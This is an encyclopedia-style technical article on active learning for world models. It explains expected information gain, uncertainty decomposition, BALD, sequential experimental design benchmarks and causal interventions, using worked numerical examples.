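# Active learning for world models: choosing which actions teach an agent most

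## World models, interventions and uncertainty

In active learning for world models, an agent chooses its actions partly to improve its *world model*, a learned model that predicts what follows from a situation and an action. The agent might be a robot, a game-playing program or the controller of a fusion experiment. It uses the model's predictions to decide what to do, and much of the model's training data comes from the agent's own actions. A robot that never opens drawers will predict badly what happens when it opens one, so it will plan poorly for tasks that involve drawers.

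*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "world model" to an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller had a separate module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. David Ha and Schmidhuber revived the idea for deep learning in 2018 and showed that an agent could train entirely inside simulations that its own model generated. According to the survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), the term can now mean either a compact model of state changes for use in planning or a video generator that takes actions as input. *世界模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), reports that DeepMind released its general-purpose world model Genie 4 in October 2026. In the same month, AMI Labs, the company that Yann LeCun chairs, presented a layered model, H-JEPA, that raised the planning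 success rate in a simulated maze from 18% to 73%.

### Planning with a model

A *state* is a description of the world at one moment, and a *transition* is one step of experience: a state, an action and the state that followed. For a robot at a table, the state might hold the positions of the gripper and a cup, and the action might be a push of two centimetres to the left. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, write a world model as a function

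T : S × A → Π(S)

where S is the set of states, A the set of actions and Π(S) the set of probability distributions over states. The output is a distribution because the same push may slide the cup on one occasion and tip it on another. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each situation.

A robot usually can't observe the state directly, so the model computes a compact internal description, called a *latent state*, from camera images. It then predicts the next latent state from the current one. The latent state can omit much of what the images show, such as the pattern on the tablecloth, which doesn't help the robot move the cup.

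*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a general planning procedure. The agent encodes its current observation and its goal, then uses the model to predict the result of each action in a candidate sequence, starting each prediction from the previous predicted state. It scores the last predicted state against the goal, revises the sequence to improve the score, and repeats. Mehta, Paria and colleagues (2021) use a version called *model-predictive control* in *An Experimental Design Perspective on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In this version, the agent carries out only a short part of the plan, often just the first action, then observes the result and plans again. Other systems, such as the Dreamer family, use the model to train a policy on imagined transitions.

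An agent discovers that a prediction was wrong only after acting on it. Wang and colleagues argue that current generative world models learn the patterns in their training data rather than the physical laws behind them. They list three symptoms: objects that vanish without cause, collisions that defy physical intuition, and identical actions that have different visual consequences at different times. A planner that searches many action sequences for the best predicted result cannot tell a real shortcut from an error in the model.

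### Watching, labelling and experimenting

Learners differ in how much control they have over where their data come from. A learner given *passive data* has none, because it fits driving footage or robot demonstrations that someone else recorded. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism of much evaluation of world models, which examines static representations learned from large, ready-made datasets, whereas people learn an unfamiliar game by trying things in it.

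*Active learning* usually means that the learner chooses which inputs to label. For example, a hospital might have a hundred thousand unlabelled scans and a radiologist with time to label two hundred. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) describes the cycle such a system would follow. The system scores each input in the pool by the expected usefulness of its label, obtains a label for the best one, adds the pair to the training set, updates the model and repeats. The scans already exist, and labelling them does not affect the patients.

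In *experimental design*, the experimenter chooses what to do to the world. *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) begins its history of the subject with the agricultural trials of the early twentieth century, and its examples of current problems include where to put a sensor and which path an instrumented aircraft should fly. The experimenter must commit to a design before seeing any results, so the method needs a model that can simulate possible results.

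Many experiments are *interventions*, actions that set part of the world to a chosen value, rather than passive observations. For example, someone who watches a barometer will find that rain tends to follow a falling needle, but these observations can't show whether the falling needle causes rain or only predicts it. Pushing the needle down by hand a few times would show that it doesn't affect the weather.

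The terms "active learning" and "experimental design" overlap. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) calls the choice between them often arbitrary, and Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, treat Bayesian active learning as a special case of adaptive design. According to Huan and colleagues, active learning researchers often select data by rules of thumb and usually want better predictions, while many experimental designers want better estimates of a model's parameters. Active learning for world models takes its name from the first field, although the agent is choosing experiments.

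### Getting to the experiment

An agent inside an environment has a harder problem than the hospital's labelling system, because it must reach a situation before it can test anything there. Mehta, Paria and colleagues separate two settings. With *transition queries*, the agent may name any state and action and receive the next state. This is realistic when the agent can query a simulator instead of the real world. In their example from fusion research, simulating 200 milliseconds of plasma can take up to an hour, so it is worth choosing each query carefully. In the ordinary setting, data arrive in *rollouts*, where the agent begins at a start state, acts, and must continue from wherever it lands. For problems with finitely many states, they cite a known bound on the number of samples needed to find a nearly optimal policy. With transition queries the bound grows in proportion to the number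 of states, while the corresponding bound for rollouts grows with the square of that number.

In a simple example, an agent starts in the first of ten rooms in a row, and the last room has a lever. Each of the first nine rooms has two doors, one to the next room and one back to the start, and the agent does not know which is which. If it could query any room directly, it could test the lever at once. If it has to walk there and picks doors at random, it must guess right nine times in a row, which happens on average once in 512 attempts. With twenty rooms, it happens about once in half a million. An agent that remembers which doors sent it back, and returns to the furthest room it has reached, needs at most ten attempts in the ten-room case. *Exploration via Planning for Information about the Optimal Trajectory* (Mehta, Char and colleagues, 2022) cites similar examples from earlier work by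 Osband and colleagues, in which learning time grows exponentially with the number of states unless the agent coordinates its exploration over many steps.

Huan and colleagues formalize the same difficulty. An experimenter who runs experiments in sequence has a *belief state*, meaning their current probabilities for the unknowns, and may also have a *physical state*, such as the position of a mobile sensor. An action can change both. A greedy rule picks each experiment for the information it yields immediately, so it will not move the sensor across an uninformative stretch to reach an informative one.

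*PlayWorld* (2026) describes exploration that reduces the model's uncertainty as much as possible as "one ideal approach", but gathers varied play instead because of practical problems on real robots. A reward computed from a video model that keeps changing can be unstable while the robot is running. The model also needs frequent updates, and the drifting reward complicates monitoring and safety. These objections concern implementation and leave open whether reducing uncertainty as much as possible is the right goal.

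### Beliefs, entropy and two sorts of uncertainty

*Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) gives a homely case of learning by acting: an agent lifts two cubes of different weights in several ways to find out how they differ. One cube is enough to introduce the mathematics. Suppose it is either hollow or solid, and the agent thinks the two equally likely. Those probabilities are its *prior*. Suppose also that a light push moves a hollow cube four times in five and a solid cube one time in five. The agent pushes, and the cube moves. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales so that the results sum to one:

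P(hollow | moved) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The new probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, are the *posterior*, and they become the prior for the next push. If the cube moves again, the probability that it is hollow rises to about 0.94. Ying and colleagues apply the same rule to whole world models. Each hypothesis is an account of how an environment works, and a good action is one whose result will distinguish between competing hypotheses.

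*Entropy* measures, in bits, how spread out a probability distribution is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, four have 2 bits, and a certain outcome has 0 bits. The entropy of the agent's belief about the cube starts at 1 bit and drops to 0.72 bits after the first successful push and 0.32 bits after the second.

*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from not knowing how the world works, and more data could remove it. *Aleatoric uncertainty* remains however much data the agent collects, because the outcome is random for this observer. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might give even odds in both cases. They could look up the word in a dictionary, but flipping the coin more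 times wouldn't help them predict the next flip. The paper also borrows the example of a weather forecaster, who may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or quite unsure of an estimate of 20% because there is too little data.

The cube has both sorts at once. Before the first push the agent gives it an even chance of moving, so the prediction has an entropy of 1 bit. If the agent knew that the cube was hollow, a push would still fail one time in five, and the prediction would have an entropy of 0.72 bits. The figure for a solid cube is the same. Of the original bit, then, 0.72 is aleatoric and the remaining 0.28 is epistemic. The general rule is

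total entropy of the prediction = average entropy if the agent knew the true hypothesis + remainder

with the first term on the right as the aleatoric part and the remainder as the epistemic part. The remainder is also the expected information gain, the average reduction in entropy about the hypothesis that the push should bring.

This way of dividing uncertainty is popular but has critics. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) show that researchers use "epistemic" for several different quantities, some based on densities, some on information and some on variances. They add that the remainder above only estimates how much predictive uncertainty would vanish with infinite data, and that the estimate is sometimes very poor. The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026)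 notes that a richer model that tracks more hidden quantities can resolve what a simpler one treats as noise. For example, a coin flip is less random to an observer with a high-speed camera.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) raises the most telling objection for an agent that has to travel to its data. Suppose a hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a learner might make observations in two regions. In the first, every observation is a fair coin flip unrelated to the bit. In the second, an observation reveals the bit exactly. All the training data come from the first region, but the learner must predict an observation in the second. Another million samples from the first region would leave its uncertainty at one bit, while a single sample from the second would remove it. The standard measure classes all of this uncertainty as epistemic, even though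 more of the same data never reduces it. If one sample in a thousand came from the second region, a hundred samples would still leave about 0.9 bits of uncertainty on average. Whether an agent can reduce its uncertainty therefore depends on where it can go, as well as on how long it keeps collecting data.

### A room with three devices

In a small invented example, we can calculate exactly how different ways of choosing actions compare. An agent is in a room with a switch, a panel and a light.

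The switch is wired either directly, so that each position has its marked effect, or in reverse, so that the two effects are swapped. The agent gives each wiring a probability of one half. The panel shows the same pattern every time the agent presses it, and before the first press, eight patterns are equally likely. Each press of the light's button turns the light on with probability one half, regardless of what happened before.

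The agent knows all of these odds but not the wiring or the panel's pattern. It is free to try the devices. Later it must use the switch once, and it will earn 1 if it chooses the right position and 0 otherwise.

Experiments with learned world models give some reason to think that what an agent tries first matters. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) reports that data from pure exploration cover more states, which generally helps agents that must learn from a fixed dataset. But agents trained only on such data performed significantly worse on two difficult tasks than agents trained on data from attempts at the task. In one task, a four-legged robot had to run using camera images, and in the other, a robot arm had to pick up and place objects. Exploration also lowered prediction error, but lower error did not always come with better performance. Bickford Smith and colleagues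 hold that reasoning about uncertainty should begin with the decision the agent will eventually have to make. A large family of exploration methods instead sets aside any particular task and sends the agent wherever the model is least certain. The two approaches disagree about whether the next action should be the one that most improves later decisions or the one that removes the most uncertainty.

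## Expected information gain

To remove as much uncertainty as possible, an agent must compare actions before it knows their outcomes. The British statistician Dennis Lindley proposed the standard way to do this in 1956. Loredo, in *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, explains that Lindley was concerned with experiments whose purpose is simply to gain knowledge. These are the norm in the physical sciences, where a study reports what the data imply and rarely ends in a decision with a known payoff. Lindley valued an experiment by how concentrated the experimenter's beliefs are expected to be afterwards, measured by entropy.

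### Two equal forms

Write θ for the unknown, x for the experiment and y for its outcome. The agent needs a prior p(θ) and a model p(y | θ, x), which gives the probability of each outcome for each possible value of the unknown. The expected information gain (EIG) is then

EIG(x) = H[θ] − E_y H[θ | y, x]

where H[θ] is the agent's present entropy about θ, and E_y averages the later entropy over the possible outcomes. The weight of each outcome is its probability under the agent's present beliefs, p(y | x) = Σ p(θ) p(y | θ, x), with the sum running over all values of θ.

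The gain has to be an average because a single outcome can leave the agent less certain than before. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the cube from the earlier example is hollow, which is an entropy of 0.47 bits. If a light push fails to move the cube, the agent becomes only 69% sure and the entropy rises to 0.89 bits. But the agent gives this outcome only a 26% chance, and if the cube moves, the entropy falls to 0.18 bits. The expected gain from the push is a little over 0.1 bits.

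Loredo derives an equal form of the EIG from the joint entropy of θ and y, the uncertainty about both together. Someone could learn θ first and then y, or y first and then θ, and the total is the same either way:

H[θ, y] = H[θ] + E_θ H[y | θ, x]

H[θ, y] = H[y | x] + E_y H[θ | y, x]

Both lines follow from splitting the joint probability into a product, which the logarithm in the entropy formula turns into a sum. Setting the right-hand sides equal and rearranging gives

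H[θ] − E_y H[θ | y, x] = H[y | x] − E_θ H[y | θ, x]

The left side is Lindley's definition, the *belief form*. The right side, the *outcome form*, is the epistemic part of the uncertainty about the outcome. For the first push on the cube, this part was 0.28 bits. Both sides equal the *mutual information* between θ and y, which is never negative.

### The three devices

In the room with the switch, the panel and the light, let θ be the switch's wiring and the panel's pattern together. The agent starts with 4 bits of entropy about θ, 1 for the wiring and 3 for the pattern. The last row of the table gives a variant in which the agent can't see clearly what the switch does, so it reads the wiring correctly only 90% of the time.

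| Action | Entropy of the outcome | Expected entropy if θ were known | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press the panel | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Try the switch | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Press the light's button | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Try the switch, 90% reliable reading | 1 bit | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits |

The light is as hard to predict as the switch, but watching it reveals nothing about the wiring or the pattern, because knowing them would not help anyone predict the light. An agent that maximises EIG presses the panel and then tries the switch, after which it has nothing left to learn.

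For the unreliable reading, the belief form gives the same answer as the table. After one reading, the agent believes one wiring is 90% likely, which leaves 0.469 bits of its original 1 bit of uncertainty. A second reading has an expected gain of 0.211 bits, because it will probably repeat what the agent already believes. Together, the two readings have an expected gain of 0.742 bits. Expected gains from successive experiments always add up in this way, provided the agent calculates each one from its updated beliefs.

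All these figures depend on what the agent treats as unknown. Rainforth and colleagues note that θ can be almost any quantity of interest, including the best point of a function or a future prediction. If θ were only the wiring, the panel would score 0.

### Confident models that disagree

*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) presents a practical method based on the outcome form. The belief form is awkward for a learned model because it requires the entropy of θ, which may have thousands of dimensions or, in the flexible models the paper studies, infinitely many. It also requires a separate posterior for every candidate query and every possible answer. With a thousand candidates and ten possible answers, choosing one query takes ten thousand updates. The outcome form needs only the current posterior, and it compares entropies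 of the answer, which is often a yes or no.

The method is called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. A query scores high when the model's average prediction is uncertain but each plausible setting of its parameters gives a confident prediction. For example, suppose ten equally plausible classifiers each estimate the probability that a photograph shows a cat. For one photograph, five give 99% and five give 1%. The average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each classifier's own prediction has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so the photograph scores 0.92 bits. For a second, badly blurred photograph, all ten give 50%. The average is again 50%, but the score is 0 because each classifier's own prediction also has an entropy of 1 bit.

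A simpler rule, *maximum entropy sampling*, drops the second term and picks the query with the least predictable answer. Loredo shows that this is correct when the noise is equally strong everywhere, because the second term is then constant. He tested the rule on simulated measurements of a star with an orbiting planet. After ten evenly spaced observations, adding one at the time the rule selected cut the uncertainty about the planet's period by more than half and reduced the product of the uncertainties in all three orbital parameters by a factor of about 5.8.

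Maximum entropy sampling fails when some actions have noisier outcomes than others. If the light in the room showed one of sixteen colours at random, its colour would have 4 bits of entropy, and the agent would choose the light over the panel every time. Houlsby and colleagues describe the same fault in classification, where such learners keep querying points close to the boundary between classes or in very noisy regions. For large neural networks, researchers often approximate the BALD comparison by training an ensemble of several models on the same data and looking for inputs on which they disagree.

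### Gaussian models and Fisher information

When beliefs and noise are both Gaussian, the EIG has an exact formula. Suppose the agent's belief about a single number θ has variance s², and a measurement returns y = xθ plus noise of variance σ². The agent chooses x, which controls how strongly θ affects the reading. A Gaussian with variance v has entropy ½ log₂(2πev). The outcome has variance x²s² + σ² beforehand, and would have variance σ² if the agent knew θ, so

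EIG(x) = ½ log₂(1 + x²s²/σ²)

If s and σ are equal, x = 1 yields half a bit and x = 3 yields 1.66 bits. The result y does not appear in the formula because, in this model, it shifts the centre of the agent's belief but does not affect how much the belief narrows. Loredo points out that in such linear problems, earlier results do not affect which experiment is best. An agent could therefore plan the whole series in advance without learning any less.

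With several unknown parameters, the *Fisher information matrix* takes the place of x²/σ². It measures how strongly the data respond to small changes in each parameter:

F(θ, x) = E_y [ g gᵀ ], where g = ∂ log p(y | θ, x) / ∂θ

In the linear Gaussian case, with Σ as the covariance matrix of the prior, the EIG becomes ½ log₂ det(I + ΣF). Designers outside the Bayesian tradition work with F directly. Since one matrix isn't simply larger or smaller than another, they must first reduce it to a single number, and the common ways of doing so go by letters:

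- D-optimality maximises the determinant of F, which minimises the volume of the region of plausible parameter values.
- A-optimality minimises the trace of F⁻¹, which is the sum of the variances of the estimates.
- T-optimality maximises the trace of F, the total information summed over parameters. (Some statisticians use the letter T for a different criterion, for telling rival models apart.)

These can lead to different experiments. For example, a robot might have to estimate a cube's weight and friction using one of three series of pushes. F is diagonal for each series, and the table also gives the EIG for independent priors with variance 1 on each parameter.

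| Series | Information about weight / friction | det F (D) | trace F⁻¹ (A) | trace F (T) | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 4 / 4 | 16 | 0.50 | 8 | 2.32 bits |
| Lopsided | 20 / 1 | 20 | 1.05 | 21 | 2.70 bits |
| One-sided | 30 / 0 | 0 | infinite | 30 | 2.48 bits |

D-optimality selects the lopsided series, A-optimality selects the even one, and T-optimality selects the one-sided series, which provides no information about friction. The EIG also ranks the lopsided series first but, unlike D-optimality, ranks the one-sided series above the even one, because the prior already limits the error in the friction estimate. As the data outweigh the prior, the EIG ranks designs by the determinants of their information matrices. None of these criteria accounts for how the estimates will be used, though a designer can weight the parameters by how much a task depends on them.

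A further difficulty with nonlinear models is that F depends on the true θ, which the experimenter is trying to find. Kerrigan, Hedman and colleagues (2026) give an example in *TESTBED*, an open-source toolkit for comparing methods of experimental design. The speed of an enzyme reaction rises with the concentration of its ingredients and then levels off. The parameters include the maximum speed and the concentration at which the reaction reaches half of it. If the maximum is known, a reading is most sensitive to the half-speed concentration when taken at exactly that concentration. According to Rainforth and colleagues, designers who use F must therefore simplify the model, plug in a best guess for θ, or average over a prior. Plugging in a guess ignores the uncertainty that motivated the experiment, and averaging over a prior is already close to a Bayesian method.

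### Estimating the gain

The sums for the three devices are short because there are few hypotheses and few outcomes. For most models, the EIG is much harder to compute. The outcome form contains log p(y | x), and p(y | x) is an average over every possible θ, so the EIG contains an average inside a logarithm inside another average.

The obvious estimator, *nested Monte Carlo*, draws a value of θ from the prior and simulates an outcome y. It then draws M fresh values of θ and averages the probability of y under each, which estimates p(y | x). It repeats this N times and averages the results. For any finite M, the estimated gain is too high on average, because the logarithm of a noisy average is too low on average. The computation required grows as N times M, and Rainforth and colleagues report that for most problems the mean squared error shrinks no faster than the amount of computation to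 the power −2/3. At that rate, reducing the typical error tenfold takes about a thousand times as much computation, compared with a hundred times for ordinary Monte Carlo.

A *contrastive* estimate turns the bias to advantage. Let θ₀ be the value that generated y, and let θ₁ to θ_L be L other draws from the prior. The estimator averages

log [ p(y | θ₀, x) / A ]

over many simulated outcomes, where A is the mean probability of y over a set of parameter values. If A covers all L + 1 values, including θ₀, the result is on average a lower bound on the EIG. If A leaves θ₀ out, the result is an upper bound. The true value lies between the two, and both converge on it as L grows.

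The lower bound is the safer target for training, but it has a ceiling. The probability of y under θ₀ is one of the terms in the mean, so the ratio can't exceed L + 1, however informative the experiment. With 2,000 contrastive samples, the ceiling is about 7.6 *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Another lower bound avoids the ceiling by training a network to predict θ from the data, then comparing the probabilities that the network and the prior give to the true θ. This bound is valid even when the network predicts badly, but it becomes looser.

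These calculations all rely on the agent's own model, both to choose the experiment and to interpret the result. In *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025), a simulated experimenter tries to locate two objects from the strength of their signals. When the model is right, measurements chosen by EIG cluster closely around both objects. When some readings are corrupted and the model doesn't allow for it, the same method explores poorly and fails to find them. A world model early in its training will be wrong in many ways, so its estimates of what it would learn may be unreliable. Rainforth and colleagues accept that rules of thumb can work better when nobody can build an accurate model.

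### Choosing a series of experiments

An agent that will run several experiments can choose them all in advance, which is called a *fixed design*, but it then cannot respond to results. The conventional adaptive method updates the posterior after each result and then picks the next experiment with the largest EIG. This method is greedy because it scores each experiment as if it were the last.

A greedy agent can learn less than one that plans ahead. Suppose the panel in the example room is locked and the key is in a drawer. Picking up the key reveals nothing, so it scores 0 bits. With time for two actions, a greedy agent tries the switch for 1 bit and then has no useful action left. An agent that plans ahead picks up the key and then presses the panel, for 3 bits.

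Greedy choice can fall short even when every experiment is available from the start. Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Design*, compare it to cutting a line into three segments as equal as possible. The best single cut is in the middle, but the best second cut then leaves one segment twice as long as the other two. They also studied a source hidden on a line, with a bell-shaped prior centred on 0 and two measurements of signal strength. The best single measurement is at 0, but a reading there depends only on how far away the source is, so it can't show which side the source is on. They trained a policy to maximise the total gain from both measurements, and it took the first at about −0.4.

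Houlsby and colleagues defend greedy selection because finding the best set of queries is generally computationally intractable, and theorists have shown that greedy choice can come close to it. They study labelling, where any query is possible at any time. An agent that moves through an environment more typically faces cases like the key in the drawer, where one action must be taken before another becomes possible.

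Deep Adaptive Design avoids both greedy choices and waiting between experiments by training a *design policy* before the experiments begin. The policy is a neural network that takes the history of experiments and outcomes and outputs the next experiment. In each round of training, a program draws a value of θ from the prior and simulates a complete series of experiments, with the network choosing each one. It scores the finished history with the contrastive lower bound, then adjusts the network to raise the score. Because the score covers the whole series, the policy can learn to take an uninformative early step that makes later experiments more informative. This works because the total EIG of a series depends only on the initial and final beliefs, so training never has to calculate the ones in between.

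One test was to find two hidden sources on a plane with 30 measurements. The trained policy spiralled outwards until it met a strong signal, then measured repeatedly nearby. It gained at least 10.9 nats, against about 9 for a conventional method that optimised each step in turn. The policy chose all 30 measurements in 0.047 seconds, while the conventional method took 8,963 seconds (about two and a half hours). Foster and colleagues suggest that the policy did better because it can plan ahead and because it avoids the conventional method's approximate posteriors, which may be poor, but this test doesn't show how much each contributed.

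Reinforcement learning can also train a design policy, as Barlas and Salako (2025) describe in *Performance Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Sequential Experimental Design*. The reward for each experiment is the amount it adds to the contrastive bound. Such methods can handle discrete sets of experiments and models that are not differentiable. Every design policy learns from simulations, so it may do badly when reality differs from them. Barlas and Salako found that the choice of learning algorithm affected how well policies coped with such differences.

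### The TestBED comparison

Researchers had usually tested these methods on different problems with different networks and budgets, which made the results hard to compare. Kerrigan and colleagues therefore tested the methods on the same eight simulated tasks. They gave each method 12 hours of training on the same type of chip, used the same kind of policy network wherever possible, and repeated each run five times. They measured the information gains with a billion contrastive samples, which makes the bounds very tight on most tasks.

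The table gives lower bounds on the EIG, in nats, for random experiments, a well-tuned fixed design, and the best of the trained policies. Action-BED, which is best on three tasks, trains its policy to reduce the loss of a later decision rather than to maximize EIG.

| Task | Random | Fixed | Best trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden sources | 8.30 | 8.87 | 18.56 (Action-BED) |
| Money now or later | 2.06 | 2.57 | 4.81 (Deep Adaptive Design) |
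| Preferences between baskets of goods | 9.70 | 11.25 | 15.77 (Action-BED) |
| Drug levels in blood | 3.37 | 4.05 | 4.08 (Deep Adaptive Design) |
| Enzyme reaction | 4.98 | 5.98 | 6.01 (Deep Adaptive Design) |
| Pendulum | 2.34 | 3.98 | 3.96 (Action-BED) |
| Cart and pole | 4.73 | 7.15 | 7.19 (Deep Adaptive Design) |
| Double pendulum | 8.47 | 12.31 | 12.05 (Deep Adaptive Design) |

No method is best on every task. Adapting to results helps a lot in the first three tasks, where a good experiment depends heavily on what earlier ones revealed. In the other five, the fixed design comes within 0.04 nats of the best policy or beats it, though its leads are small relative to the variation between runs. Kerrigan and colleagues conclude that good strategies score barely differently from ordinary ones on several popular tasks.

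The three mechanical tasks most closely resemble an agent learning a world model, because each push changes the situation for the next. They also show why planning ahead helps. When the pendulum hangs at rest, its response to a push depends on its mass and length only through a single combination of the two, so no push can separate them. The agent has to swing it first, which takes several steps. With the cart and pole, a push reveals nothing about the pole's mass until the pole has tilted. A fixed design can include these preparatory pushes because it optimises all 50 pushes together. It also has little need to adapt, since the prior already puts the masses and lengths within about 10% of their typical values.

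ALINE, a method trained to value each experiment only for its immediate gain, scored 2.63 on the pendulum and 4.74 on the cart and pole, compared with 2.34 and 4.73 for random pushes. These results are consistent with the argument against greedy choice, but Kerrigan and colleagues suggest that having to choose from a limited random sample of candidate pushes may also have lowered ALINE's scores.

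Adding a *time embedding*, an extra input that gives the network the number of the current step, mattered more than the choice between some methods. On the task with two hidden sources, it raised Deep Adaptive Design from 5.65 nats, which is worse than random, to 14.33, and from 12.05 to 15.42 with an older and simpler type of network. Action-BED rose from 9.42 to 18.56, while the reinforcement learning method hardly changed. The time embedding probably helps because the best experiment depends on how many remain. It makes sense to search widely with 29 measurements left, but to refine the best estimate when only one is left.

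The ceiling on the contrastive bound also affected the results. In separate three-hour runs on the same task, Deep Adaptive Design reached 12.57 nats when trained with 256 contrastive samples and 14.62 with 4,096. Increasing the number to 16,384 halved the training steps that fit in three hours but left the result about the same.

Kerrigan and colleagues also tested how useful each policy's data were by training a new network to estimate θ from them. In the drug task, Deep Adaptive Design gathered the most information, 4.08 nats, and the estimates from its data had a mean squared error of 0.73. A policy trained together with a network that predicts θ gathered 3.72 nats, but its error was about half as large, at 0.38. Almost all of this error comes from one of the three parameters, the volume through which the drug spreads, because its values are far larger than those of the other two, whereas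 the EIG does not give that parameter extra weight for its larger values.

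## Interventions that reveal causes

An action has zero EIG when every hypothesis predicts the same outcomes for it. This is often true of passive observation when the hypotheses are about cause and effect, as with the barometer and the rain.

### Two lamps

Suppose X and Y are two lamps. Each is on (1) half the time, and one of them copies the other correctly 90% of the time, but the agent doesn't know which is the copy. It gives each possibility a probability of one half. If Y copies X, both lamps are on together with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If X copies Y, the answer is the same, and so is the rest of the table:

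| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| X = 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Watching the lamps therefore gives the agent 0 bits of information about the causal direction. After a million observations, the agent would know the 90% figure very precisely but would still give each direction a probability of one half.

Now the agent sets X to 1 itself, overriding whatever normally controls it. If Y copies X, then Y will be 1 with probability 0.9. If X copies Y, the change has no effect on Y, which will be 1 with probability 0.5. The average of the two is 0.7. Writing H(p) for the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p,

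EIG = H(0.7) − ½ [H(0.9) + H(0.5)] = 0.881 − ½ (0.469 + 1) = 0.147 bits

If Y is 1, the probability that Y is the copy rises to 0.64, and if Y is 0, it falls to 0.17. On average, about a dozen such trials bring the odds to 100 to 1.

Statisticians write do(X = 1) for setting X to 1, to distinguish it from observing that X is 1. Here P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is 0.9 whichever lamp is the copy, while P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.9 if Y is the copy and 0.5 if X is.

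Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bayesian Active Learning for Bivariate Causal Discovery* that information gain may be a poor measure of how reliably an experiment settles the direction of causation. They treat the question as a hypothesis test and choose interventions by the Bayes factor, the ratio of the data's probabilities under the two hypotheses. For the lamps, observing Y = 1 gives a factor of 1.8 in favour of Y being the copy, and observing Y = 0 gives a factor of 5 against it.

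### Learning from someone else's actions

A world model trained on recordings can have the same problem. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) gives an example in which a demonstrator sees a coin and chooses the action, 0 or 1, that matches it, but the recording omits the coin. In one environment the outcome copies the action, and in the other it copies the coin. The two environments produce identical recordings because the action and outcome always match. If a learner chose action 1 regardless of the coin, the outcome would be 1 every time in the first environment and half the time in the second.

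Recordings also don't show what happens after actions that the demonstrator never takes. In another of Yu's examples, the demonstrator always takes action 0 and earns ½. Action 1 earns 1 in one version of the environment and 0 in the other. A learner that has only the recordings must take action 1 with the same probability p in both versions, so it falls short of the best choice by (1 − p)/2 in the first and p/2 in the second. The larger shortfall is at least ¼. A learner that tries action 1 once knows which version it is in and can choose correctly from then on.

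An agent's own actions count as interventions if nothing missing from its records influences both its choice and the outcome. Choosing actions at random guarantees this. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026) trained world models on recordings of agents coordinating. Such models can treat the effects of another agent's intentions as physical laws. For example, a driving model might learn to accelerate because the next car moves, when the real reason is that the light has turned green. The researchers replaced a fraction of the experts' actions with random ones, and the models' errors fell as that fraction rose. The errors fell by up to a factor of about a hundred when the agents later behaved adversarially.

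Among 1,240 trained models, those with more accurate causal graphs also predicted better in new conditions. The link disappeared when Ghosh and colleagues compared models trained with the same fraction of random actions, so in these experiments the interventions in the data mattered more than the graph's accuracy.

### Choosing interventions to learn a graph

A *causal graph* has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and the methods below assume that no chain of arrows leads back to its start. Observation can settle the direction of some arrows. Murphy's *Active Learning of Causal Bayes Net Structure* explains that the graphs X → Y → Z, X ← Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z all imply that X and Z are independent once Y is known, so observation can't distinguish them. The graph X → Y ← Z implies a different pattern, which observation can detect. He and Geng (2008) explain that observational data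 usually narrow the possibilities to a class of equivalent graphs, and that experiments are needed to identify the correct graph within that class.

Suppose an agent has narrowed the possibilities to the three equivalent graphs, each with probability ⅓, and can repeat each intervention until it is sure which variables respond. Setting Y affects only Z in the first graph, both X and Z in the second, and only X in the third, so it identifies the graph and yields log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Setting X affects the other variables in the first graph but does nothing in the second or third, so it yields only 0.92 bits. An agent that picks interventions at random will often choose a less informative one.

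*Active Learning for Structure in Bayesian Networks* (Tong and Koller, 2001) and a report by Murphy from the same year turned this reasoning into general methods. In both, the learner keeps a posterior over graphs and updates it after each intervention. In Murphy's method, the learner chooses the intervention with the largest expected information gain (EIG) about the whole graph.

To predict the result of an intervention under a given graph, the learner deletes every arrow into the variable it will set, because it now controls that variable. It keeps the other arrows. When it learns from the result, it doesn't count the value it imposed as evidence about how the variable normally behaves.

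Tong and Koller used a different score, which adds up the uncertainty about each pair of variables. In the example with three graphs, the uncertainty is 0.92 bits for X and Y and 0.92 bits for Y and Z. The sum, 1.84 bits, exceeds the true total of 1.58 because learning one arrow's direction can help settle the other's. Murphy considers the entropy of the whole graph better motivated, but acknowledges that Tong and Koller's method is faster.

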